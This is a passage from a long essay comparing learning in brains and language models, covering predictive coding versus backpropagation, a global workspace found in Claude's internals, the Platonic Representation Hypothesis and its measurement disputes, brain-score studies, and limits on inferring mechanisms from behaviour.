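In the predictive coding version, the output stays fixed at the target of 2.5 and the middle unit settles at 1.2, the value that minimises the sum of the squared errors. The error at the middle unit is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and the error at the output is 2.5 − 2 × 1.2 = 0.1. Each weight changes in proportion to the error just after it times the activity just before it, which gives 0.2 for the first weight and 0.12 for the second. The ratio of the two changes is about 1.7 instead of 2. If the output error counts for only a hundredth as much, the middle unit barely moves from 1 and the ratio rises to 1.98.

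The attraction for neuroscientists is that each connection needs only information available at its two ends. The price is a list of conditions, which brains seem to meet to very different degrees:

| Condition for approximating backpropagation | Do brains meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each connection changes using local information | Probably, with help from chemical signals that reach many cells at once |
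| Errors can travel back between levels | Feedback connections are common in the cortex |
| Backward connections match the forward ones in strength | No known mechanism copies the strengths, though learning in both directions might roughly align them |
| Some signals carry errors separately from predictions | Some cells in the mouse visual cortex respond to a mismatch between movement and sight, but their role is disputed |
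| Activity settles before the connections change | Possible, but hard to reconcile with input that keeps changing |
| Settled activity stays close to what it was before the target arrived | No good evidence |

Later work still required conditions, though different ones. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley showed in 2020 that the approximation extends to many modern network designs if the original predictions stay fixed while the errors settle. Song and colleagues got an exact match in *Can the Brain Do Backpropagation?* (2020), but only by changing each layer's weights at a specific moment. Whittington and Bogacz's network also differs from Rao and Ballard's model of the cortex in the direction of its predictions, which run from the input towards the answer rather than from the interpretation down towards the senses.

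The brain may also be better off not approximating backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity* that new learning interferes less with old learning when neural activity changes a lot before any connection does. They also argue that this process fits several experiments on people and animals better than backpropagation does. If they are right, predictive coding is most useful where it differs from backpropagation, the rule that trains language models.

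### Alexander's argument about levels

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* mainly argues that prediction describes how people and language models are trained, but not how they think. A child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult who carries the one isn't predicting anybody's words. This argument requires much less than an exact match between the two learning rules, and Alexander calls the brain's learning a close but not exact analogue of next-token prediction.

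Alexander's best evidence comes from an actual next-token prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude decides where to break a line of text. They found that it represents the position in the line along a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by, in effect, rotating such curves. Six dimensions allow more precision than one, without the waste of using a separate dimension for each position. The nearest equivalent Alexander found in the brain is a group of cells that track an animal's location and whose joint activity lies on a doughnut-shaped surface.

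This is a good answer to people who infer from the training task that a model can't think. It is weaker evidence that people and models think alike, because two systems can both do something other than predict words and still do quite different things. The curve and the doughnut may also get their shapes from what each system has to track, since a position in a line varies in one dimension and a location on the ground varies in two.

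### Induction by difference-making

Brains and neural networks could also share a rule by following the same logic of inference, even if they carry it out through different mechanisms. Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, argues that language models use the same kind of induction as experimental science, which he calls variational induction. For example, someone in an unfamiliar room can find out which switch works the ceiling light by flipping one at a time. As long as nothing else changes, a switch is relevant if flipping it changes the light and irrelevant if it doesn't. In this kind of induction, evidence comes mainly from varying the circumstances, and repeating the same observation adds little.

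Pietsch applies this to sentences such as "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'". Changing "dog" to "cat" or "German" to "French" changes the last word, but changing "word" to "token" does not. A model that misses either fact will predict some of the training sentences badly, so gradient descent, which reduces the error, should gradually push it towards the right distinctions. Language models' training error is also lowest when their probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so a word that follows a certain context in three cases out of four should get a probability of 75%. As further support, Pietsch points out that developers seek out varied training text and delete repeated sentences.

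Pietsch concedes that models don't apply the method of difference directly and that gradient descent can get stuck. The data can also be too limited. If the only other training sentence were "the English token 'cat' translates to the French 'chat'", three words would have changed at once, and nothing would show which of them mattered. He answers that networks have to compress what they learn, which favours simple solutions.

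The argument explains why a model with low error must have picked up many real dependencies. But it would apply equally to a Bayesian learner, or anything else that predicted varied text well, so it describes what successful learners learn, not how they learn it. Learning by experiment is also very different from learning by observation. A model in pretraining, the main phase of next-token prediction, can't arrange a comparison in which only one thing changes. This seems to be why GPT-4 had trouble counting letters. How often a number appears in text affected its answers, even though that is irrelevant to how many letters are in a list.

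### How human learning differs

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, accepts much of the case for a general learning algorithm in the cortex, but he argues that innate circuits elsewhere in the brain shape what it learns. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two parts. The learning part includes the cortex and begins life with almost no useful knowledge. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate circuits that detect things like pain, hunger and perhaps a friendly face, and it sends the learning part rewards and other training signals. Two brains with the same cortical learning rules but different steering would therefore come to want and think about different things.

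Byrnes has also pointed out that pretraining turns predictions directly into behaviour. A model that learns to predict what a person would write next will write it when run. People can predict a sound, such as a dog's bark, without making it themselves. Companies later train their models with rewards, but they choose those rewards to suit a product, and the training starts from a system that already imitates people.

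Felin and Holweg object to the view of minds as predictors. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), they argue that AI systems learn from existing data, while people form theories that go against the data and then look for evidence. They give the example of the Wright brothers, who pursued powered flight when many experts thought it hopeless. They also argue that a language model trained on the writings available in Galileo's day would have repeated the claim that the Sun goes round the Earth. The Galileo example is weaker than it seems, because most people who read those writings believed the same. Galileo had a telescope, and a learner limited to old books would have been at a disadvantage whatever its learning rule. The Wright brothers are a better example, because they chose which data to collect and built a wind tunnel to get them. Pretraining gives a model no such choice, although later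 training in which it acts and learns from the results gives it some.

Children and language models learn from very different amounts of data. Warstadt and colleagues (2023), who organise the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child is exposed to less than 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-3's training text was about 400 billion tokens by Pietsch's figures, roughly 4,000 times as much. A child also learns from what it sees, touches and does, so a word count understates its data.

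Brains and language models also differ in the timing of their learning. Developers shuffle the training text so that the model doesn't forget one kind while learning another. People can't shuffle their experiences, so the brain must protect old knowledge in some other way. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. People also keep learning for life, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed during use.

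### Would a shared rule produce a shared algorithm?

Even if all these objections failed and the cortex did use something very close to backpropagation, the ferrets suggest that little would follow about whether people and language models learn the same algorithms. The same patch of cortex, presumably with the same learning rule, came to process sounds in one animal and sights in another. The algorithm a system learns also depends on its data, starting point, training signals and architecture, and people and language models differ in all four. The learning rule would matter more if those conditions were identical.

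Different rules can also produce the same algorithm. In the chain of three units, both rules can eventually bring the output to 2.5. They end with slightly different pairs of weights, but in both cases the chain multiplies twice. When a problem has few good solutions, different ways of learning may arrive at the same one. Researchers can look inside the trained systems to try to find out whether brains and networks have done so.

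### A global workspace in language models

Some striking recent evidence of this kind concerns global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, many specialised brain processes work separately and unconsciously, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. A person can then report that information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in several versions of Anthropic's Claude.

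Their tool, the Jacobian lens, belongs to a family of "lenses". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that these translate a network's internal states into tokens. At each layer, the team calculated how a small change in the internal state would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to separate the model's general readiness to say a word from its use of that word in one context. The result is one direction in the internal state for each token. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The J-space is the team's name for the states that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

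The main experiments swapped one concept for another inside the model. Completing "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the concept "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The "spider" direction was active in Claude's middle layers, and when the team replaced it with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

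The team also tested whether swapping any representation of the concept would have the same effect as swapping these directions. For 90 questions, they used another method to find the model's representation of the unspoken concept, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer 61% of the time, though that part held only about 10 to 15% of the variation. Swapping the rest changed the answer 28% of the time, and only 6% when the team also held the J-space part constant.

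The model could also use information in the J-space for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" there changed its answers about the capital, language and continent. Such swaps worked less reliably overall, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and they worked least well with number words.

The model could still do routine processing without the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage with "Spanish" swapped for "French", it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten most active directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements, but performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out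 its steps, presumably because it then had less to store internally.

Anthropic invited three independent responses to the paper and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In the first, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory's account of the brain, suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for flexible processing. They also list three differences between the brain and Claude. The brain keeps information in its workspace by circulating it in loops, while Claude's layers run in one direction for each token. Their theory predicts dedicated neurons, but the J-space is spread over units that also have other functions. Human working memory holds three or four items, while the J-space holds 25 directions, although later analyses suggest that these amount to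 about six distinct ideas.

Another expected feature is a sudden commitment to one interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by giving the model artificial inputs that blended the names of two countries. The early layers reflected both countries roughly in proportion to the blend. The internal state settled on one country or the other from a little over a third of the way through the network.

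In their response, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and his co-authors accept that some representations in Claude are unusually accessible, but they are not convinced that these form a single workspace. Different representations might become accessible through unrelated mechanisms. The lens picks out directions that influence the model's later output, so the finding that these directions have wide influence could partly reflect how the team chose them.

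Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and colleagues reproduced the central findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping in the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Replacing "France" may therefore simply push the model towards a different capital, because a country and its capital have similar representations. The evidence against this is better in Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

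The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* is harsher, calling the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. That complaint may be fair about consciousness, but it is weaker against the claims about processing, because the swaps could have failed, and often did with number words.

If the resemblance holds up, it supports a shared organisation but not a shared learning rule. Backpropagation produced Claude's workspace in a network without the brain's loops, though nobody designed the training to do so. The workspace probably arose because Claude, like the brain, has to reuse intermediate results for many purposes, and because it learned from text written by people who have a workspace. Two systems can also share this organisation and reason differently within it. If the column adder stored its carry in a workspace and the estimating adder stored its rough total,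 both could report what they had stored while still adding by different methods.

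## Do capable systems come to represent the world in the same way?

People and language models learn about the same world, though they may learn by different rules. If success requires certain knowledge, capable systems should all end up with it, however they learned. They might even arrange what they know in the same way, with cats close to dogs and both far from lorries. Theorems address the claim about shared knowledge, while the evidence for a shared arrangement comes from measurements inside networks and brains.

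### What a competent agent must know

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent chooses well under a large set of interventions on its environment, and knows of each one, an observer can work out from its choices which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. Jamming a barometer's needle at "fair" is one such intervention. Someone who knows only that the needle and the weather go together will still rely on the needle when deciding whether to take an umbrella, while someone who knows that air pressure causes both will ignore it. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best possible, the observer's reconstruction is slightly inaccurate.

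To recover the probabilities, Richens and Everitt mix two interferences in varying proportions and find the proportion at which the agent changes its decision. At that proportion the two options are equally good, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. The proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the relevant variables, just as taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather. It also assumes that no single decision is best in every circumstance, because someone who could carry an umbrella every day without inconvenience wouldn't need to know anything about barometers.

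In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to agents that pursue goals over many steps. They assumed an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see its current state and get from any state to any other. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. An observer of a competent agent can approximately recover the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

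Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. The observer asks the agent to press it ten times and make the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent has to commit to one of these goals with its first move. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches at 7, and 7 out of 10 gives the right probability. An agent that guarantees only half the best possible chance could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Longer goals give better estimates, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of presses.

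An agent with only single-step goals must know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, so we can infer almost nothing about the probabilities from its choices.

The theorem constrains what a competent agent knows but not how it works. The observer recovers the model from choices alone, so two agents that always make the same choices yield the same model. One might simulate the door, while the other looks up its choices for each goal in an enormous table. Both "contain" the model in the theorem's sense, although the number 0.7 may not appear in the table. The theorem's assumptions also fit people and language models poorly, since neither can observe the full state of its surroundings and nobody has shown that either is competent at every goal of a given length.

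### Why more tasks should leave fewer solutions

A less formal argument goes further, concluding that capable systems should be alike inside. There are fewer ways to do a harder task, so two systems that succeed at it should be more similar. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2021). For example, keeping a rough total within four of the correct sum is much harder for six-digit numbers than for two-digit ones, so a test with six-digit numbers would eliminate many estimating adders but not the column adder. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applies the principle to systems that do many tasks. Each additional task rules out some internal representations that were good enough for the others, so few would work for a system that can do everything. Consistent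 with this, Méloux, Portet and colleagues found fewer valid explanations for small networks that had learned several tasks.

Extra requirements can only shrink a fixed set of candidates, but a bigger network can implement solutions that a smaller one can't, so the set of candidates grows along with the number of tasks. Huh and colleagues answer that deep networks prefer simple solutions and that larger ones do so more strongly. If so, much of the argument depends on a shared inductive bias rather than on the tasks.

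Another weakness is that some internal differences never affect the output, so no test of outputs can rule them out. The chain of three units in the discussion of backpropagation multiplied its input by 1 and then by 2. A chain that multiplies by 2 and then by 1 always gives the same output, but its middle unit is twice as active. In a network with many middle units, scaling the activity of only some of them changes which inputs have similar representations, yet later weights can reverse the scaling so that the output stays the same.

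Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tested this on linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. They trained pairs of these networks from different random starting weights. Without any extra constraint, none of the 48 pairs met the study's standards for agreement about distances or nearest neighbours, and more data didn't help. When the training also penalised large weights, the pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. The task was the same, so a detail of the training procedure made the representations converge.

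### Two ways to compare representations

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Pictures and sentences are similarly different projections of one reality, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on text could both recover that reality. Huh and colleagues show that certain idealised learners would represent identical distances between things if each observation corresponded to exactly one event in the world. Real pictures and sentences don't meet this condition. A photograph of a street contains many details that no caption mentions, and no photograph can show that a treaty expired last year.

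To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The fifth unit in one network doesn't correspond to the fifth unit in another, so they compared relations between items instead of the activity of individual units. If a picture of a cat is close to a picture of a dog in the vision model, their captions should be close in the language model.

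Researchers measure this agreement in several ways, which can give conflicting results. Imagine three models that each represent four things by a single number:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Car | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Lorry | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Nearest neighbours shared with A | – | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| CKA with A | – | 0.64 | 0.93 |

Mutual nearest neighbours is the simpler measure. For each item, it measures what share of the k closest items are the same in both models. With k = 1, A and B agree completely, because in both models the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the car and the lorry. In C, the dog and the car are closest to each other, so C agrees with A only on the nearest neighbours of the cat and the lorry.

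Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes the sizes of all the relations into account. It has three steps:

1. **Centre.** Subtract each model's average position. A becomes −2, −1, 1, 2 and B becomes −1, −2, 2, 1.
2. **Multiply.** For every pair of items, multiply their positions (for representations with several numbers, multiply them one by one and add up the results). This gives each model a table K, with large positive entries for items that lie far from the centre in the same direction.
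3. **Compare.** Multiply matching entries of the two tables, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the tables.

In symbols, CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖). CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. When each item has only one number, CKA is the squared correlation, which for A and B is 8² / (10 × 10) = 0.64. For A and C it is 0.93, because C keeps all four items in the same order as A with similar spacing. CKA therefore rates C as more like A than B is, the reverse of the other measure's ranking.

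Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two models mainly by the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the models had in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01. The researchers left open whether a score of 0.16 shows strong agreement with a lot of noise or simply weak agreement.

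### How much of the agreement is chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that part of the apparent convergence comes from the measures. The nearest-neighbour score expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, whatever the size of the models. The CKA score expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions the representations use. In the example with one number per item, it is one-third. But if two models each spread the four items evenly over three dimensions, every item is equally far from every other, so CKA is 1 even if one model's cat is matched with the other's lorry. Larger models tend to use more dimensions, so their CKA scores can rise even if they have learned nothing in common.

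The number of layers causes a similar problem. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, while two with 10 layers each have only 100, so the deeper models will tend to get a higher top score by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling. They matched pictures with the wrong captions, recalculated the highest score over all layers, and repeated this many times. They then rescaled the scores so that the threshold exceeded by only 5% of the shuffled results became 0 and a perfect score remained 1. If the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

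Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Even when the models had the same neighbours for an item, the distances to those neighbours differed. They therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on an overall geometry.

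This weakens the original evidence less than it may seem, because Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only a very weak trend with CKA, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. Bangachev and colleagues also suggest why models would agree about neighbours but not about distances. Suppose every model represents a thing as a sum of its attributes, so that a cat is roughly "animal" plus "pet" plus "furry". Things that share many attributes will be close together in every model, but one model may give "pet" a lot of weight and another very little, which changes the distances. They also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks like search, agree more about common words than about rare ones. That fits the idea that some of the disagreement is noise from too little data,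 but it also suggests that agreement depends on how well the training text covers a topic.

### What exactly converges?

In a September 2026 preprint, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Comparing nearest neighbours tests small-scale structure and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA tests the whole structure and depends on distances. You, Jang and colleagues therefore added a measure that covers the whole structure but ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. In the four-item example, A's tree links the cat to the dog, the dog to the car and the car to the lorry. C has the same tree, although only half its nearest neighbours match A's. B's tree shares only two of A's three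 links, although all its nearest neighbours match.

With the same kind of data and the same calibration, agreement about trees increased with capability much as agreement about neighbours did. You and colleagues then gave shared links less credit the more their lengths differed. At a tolerant setting, where a link loses about 9% of its credit for a 10% difference in length, both measures kept roughly 85% of their original value. At a setting ten times stricter, they kept between 35% and 39%, and at one ten times stricter again, less than 6%. A stricter standard is bound to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that agreement also increased less with capability as the standard became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are related at both small and large scales, and much less on exact distances.

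In October, Shi and colleagues responded to both papers. They found that about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the neighbour measure and adds only limited evidence about overall structure.

Their reply to Gröger and colleagues concerns the shuffling. CKA's chance level varies between layers, and the threshold for the highest score depends on the layers where that level is highest, which need not be the layers where the two models agree. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40. Calibration reverses their order, giving the small model about 0.38 and the larger one 0.25.

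Something like this happened in several families of language models. The table gives the correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed middle or final layers and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that convergence on a global geometry remains an open question.

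That seems right, but the evidence is weak on both sides. The comparison includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to establish a trend. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it wouldn't. The neighbour trend is less secure than Gröger and colleagues suggested. For BLOOMZ's middle layers, it went from 0.84 to −0.92 when Shi and colleagues omitted a step that clips extreme values.

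The score also depends on the number of items compared. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that agreement about ten nearest neighbours falls sharply on much larger collections of pictures and captions. Shi and colleagues found the same when they increased a collection from 256 pictures to 16,384, and the typical score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The larger collection makes the test stricter. A picture's ten nearest neighbours out of 16,384 are much more similar to it than its ten nearest out of 256, so the models have to agree about finer details. The score expected by chance also fell, from about 0.04 to 0.0006, so agreement rose from roughly twice chance to 14 times chance. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the score stayed fairly stable.

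On the whole, vision and language models overlap in which things they represent as similar much more than chance would predict, and the overlap is usually greater for more capable models. But most of the items they represent as closest to a given item still differ, and how much the overlap grows with capability depends on choices that nobody has a principled way to make.

### Trained and untrained networks

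Even agreement well above chance need not come from learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, a preprint from May, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models with one another on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Across their main group of 14 models, the average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions, whose weights were still random. The models also shared more nearest neighbours before training (59%) than after (44%), so CKA's chance level can't be the whole explanation. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and training makes them less alike, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies.

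The result shows that a high similarity score, such as 0.612, is weak evidence of shared understanding without an untrained baseline. But it doesn't show that training removed something that matters. All the untrained networks were Transformers given the same problems, and a random network passes on a scrambled version of its input, so two problems with similar wording or length will probably have similar representations in any of them. The similarity between trained networks may instead come from the problems' meaning, and one overall score can't distinguish the two sources.

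Training did bring models closer together in a more controlled experiment. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a task with a rope. The predictors all had the same design, but each received images processed by a different ready-made image network. After one pass through the training data, the predictors mostly agreed less about neighbours than the image networks did. By the tenth pass their agreement had often risen again, especially for predictors using Transformer-based image networks. The predictor using ResNet, an older design, remained the least similar to the reference model. It was also the worst at most tasks, though in the maze it did slightly better than three models that were closer to the reference. So a shared task can make representations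 more alike, but it doesn't guarantee that all successful systems will converge.

Usama and Chang also report that similarity between models falls sharply partway through the network. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the internal state whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models process the question in a similar way and then reason differently. They may be right, but the drop could also arise because the last layers prepare each model's output, and these models have different vocabularies and styles. The dividing point is also where the classifier begins to succeed, which isn't necessarily where the model's answer is determined.

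In science and popular misconceptions, the models' representations were more alike on problems that most models failed than on problems that most solved. In mathematics, they were more alike on easy problems (a CKA of 0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). This pattern fits the argument about tasks and solutions well. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has only a few correct methods, so models that succeed have to resemble one another, whereas a science question can be answered in many ways. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs an independent test, for instance in formal logic.

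### Comparisons with the human brain

If representations converge because all learners face the same world, brains should be part of the convergence. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent studies that compared language models with brain scans. All of them used fMRI, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. In 22 of them, the design was roughly as follows:

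1. People read, listen to or watch something in a scanner, and the model processes the same material.
2. The researchers fit a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the model's internal activity.
3. They test the formula on material they held back. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the brain score.

Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that GPT-2 XL could predict almost all the variation in people's brain activity as they read short passages, excluding noise that no model could predict. Antonello and colleagues (2023) found that brain scores, which measure how well a model predicts brain activity, rise by about the same amount each time a language model's size is multiplied by a given factor. A 240-fold increase, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, improved the scores by about 15%. López-Cardona and colleagues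 describe a comparison of 25 models by Aw and colleagues, in which training models to follow instructions improved scores by an average of 6%. Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit from such training when they compared models of equal size.

Simpler explanations can account for some of this success. Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed data that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. The original method split scans taken moments apart between the fitting data and the test data. With this split, a formula based only on how close together in time the scans were predicted brain activity better than the language models did. Sentence length and position were enough to explain why untrained models also predicted brain activity better than one might expect.

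The benefit of size is also in doubt, because a larger model gives the formula more numbers to work with and may fit better for that reason alone. According to the review, Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. López-Cardona and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the evidence as a whole supports the Platonic hypothesis, which seems generous given how much the results depend on the controls.

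Hosseini and colleagues found that language models trained on 100 million words, roughly the amount a child encounters, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training made the models better at predicting text but not at predicting brain activity. The models seem to acquire whatever they share with the brain early in training. It might be general knowledge of words and grammar rather than the later abilities that people argue about.

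### From representations to algorithms

Similar representations aren't good evidence for similar algorithms, because two systems can use the same representation differently. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores can't even establish what a state represents. They use an old problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a certain pattern of brain activity occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. The pattern is correlated with dogs, with dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and with a certain image on the retina, so correlation doesn't settle which of these it represents. Landau and Keren propose looking at how the rest of the system uses the pattern. If it makes the person reach for a lead, it probably represents a dog, and the person has mistaken the horse for one.

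The two adders show that systems can share a representation but use different algorithms. Both have a state that encodes the last digit of the sum, so the states for 36 + 59 and 72 + 13 are close together within each adder. A researcher who compared only those states would find perfect agreement and miss the difference in algorithm. Systems can also use the same algorithm with different representations, as with the device that carried in binary.

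In a stronger test, Li and colleagues connected the early layers of one predictor to the later layers of another through a small network trained to translate between them. For several pairs of good models, the combination planned almost as well as the originals. The early layers' states must therefore have contained what the later layers needed, in a form the small network could translate. But the later layers still processed those states in their own way, so the two models can exchange an intermediate result without necessarily computing or using it by the same steps.

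Agreement over a whole series of intermediate results would be stronger evidence that two systems use similar algorithms. If both depend on the same results in the same order, their algorithms can differ only in how they get from one result to the next. In principle, researchers can look for such a series in two artificial networks, because they can record and change every state of both. Brain scans of the kind in López-Cardona and colleagues' review are much less suitable, because the blood-flow signal lags several seconds behind the neural activity and blurs it over time. Someone in the scanner could finish adding 36 and 59 before the signal from the first step peaked.

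## Why can observed behaviour fit many different mechanisms?

Brain scans are too slow to follow the steps a person takes in doing a sum, so psychologists mostly infer those steps from answers, errors and response times. Philosophers, mathematicians and psychologists have studied what such inferences can establish, and they found several limits. More data removes some of these limits, but others would remain even after every possible test.

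### Failed predictions and rival theories

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To get a prediction, a scientist has to combine the hypothesis with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the result doesn't show which. Suppose a psychologist believes that people add column by column and predicts that 36 + 59, which requires carrying, will take them longer than 32 + 51. If both sums take equally long, people may not be adding by columns, carrying may be too quick to measure, or the participants may have remembered the answer to 36 + 59.

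The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. In later work he considered whether two incompatible theories of the world could both fit every possible observation. Duhem's point doesn't imply that they could. The psychologist could find the faulty assumption by using unfamiliar sums or a better timer, but if two theories predict all the same observations, no experiment can show which is right.

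Duhem's problem arises in every experiment on a person or a model, and the remedy is usually another experiment. Rival theories that fit all the evidence would be more damaging to the claim that people and AI systems share a method, because we could not infer the same mechanism from the same behaviour. The claim that such rivals exist throughout science is controversial. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected in 1991 that new instruments and background knowledge change what scientists can observe, so theories that fit the same evidence now may not do so later. But we can prove that such rivals exist for a system known only by its inputs and outputs.

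### Moore's sealed machines

The mathematician Edward Moore studied this situation in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a limited number of internal states. Each input symbol either moves the machine to another state or leaves it in the same one, and each state has a fixed output. An experimenter can enter symbols and read the outputs but can't open the machine.

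A parity checker is a simple example. It receives 0s and 1s, and its light is on whenever the number of 1s so far is odd. It needs only two states, "odd" and "even".

A counter with ten states, numbered 0 to 9, starts at 0, moves up one state whenever it receives a 1 and stays where it is when it receives a 0. Once it reaches 9, it stays there. Its light is on in the odd-numbered states. The counter and the parity checker agree on all 1,022 sequences of one to nine symbols. Of the 1,024 sequences of ten symbols, they disagree only on ten 1s in a row, after which the counter's light is wrongly on.

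Testing longer sequences would show that this counter gets stuck, but another could get stuck at 99 or at 999. Moore proved that for any finite set of tests run on a machine, some other machine would give the same results on those tests but a different result on a further one.

The situation changes if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states. Suppose a sealed box has at most ten. The experimenter can compare it with the parity checker as follows:

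1. List the box's ten possible states together with the parity checker's two, and put them into two groups according to whether the light is on.
2. Split a group whenever the same symbol takes two of its members into different groups. This separates states that behave differently one symbol later.
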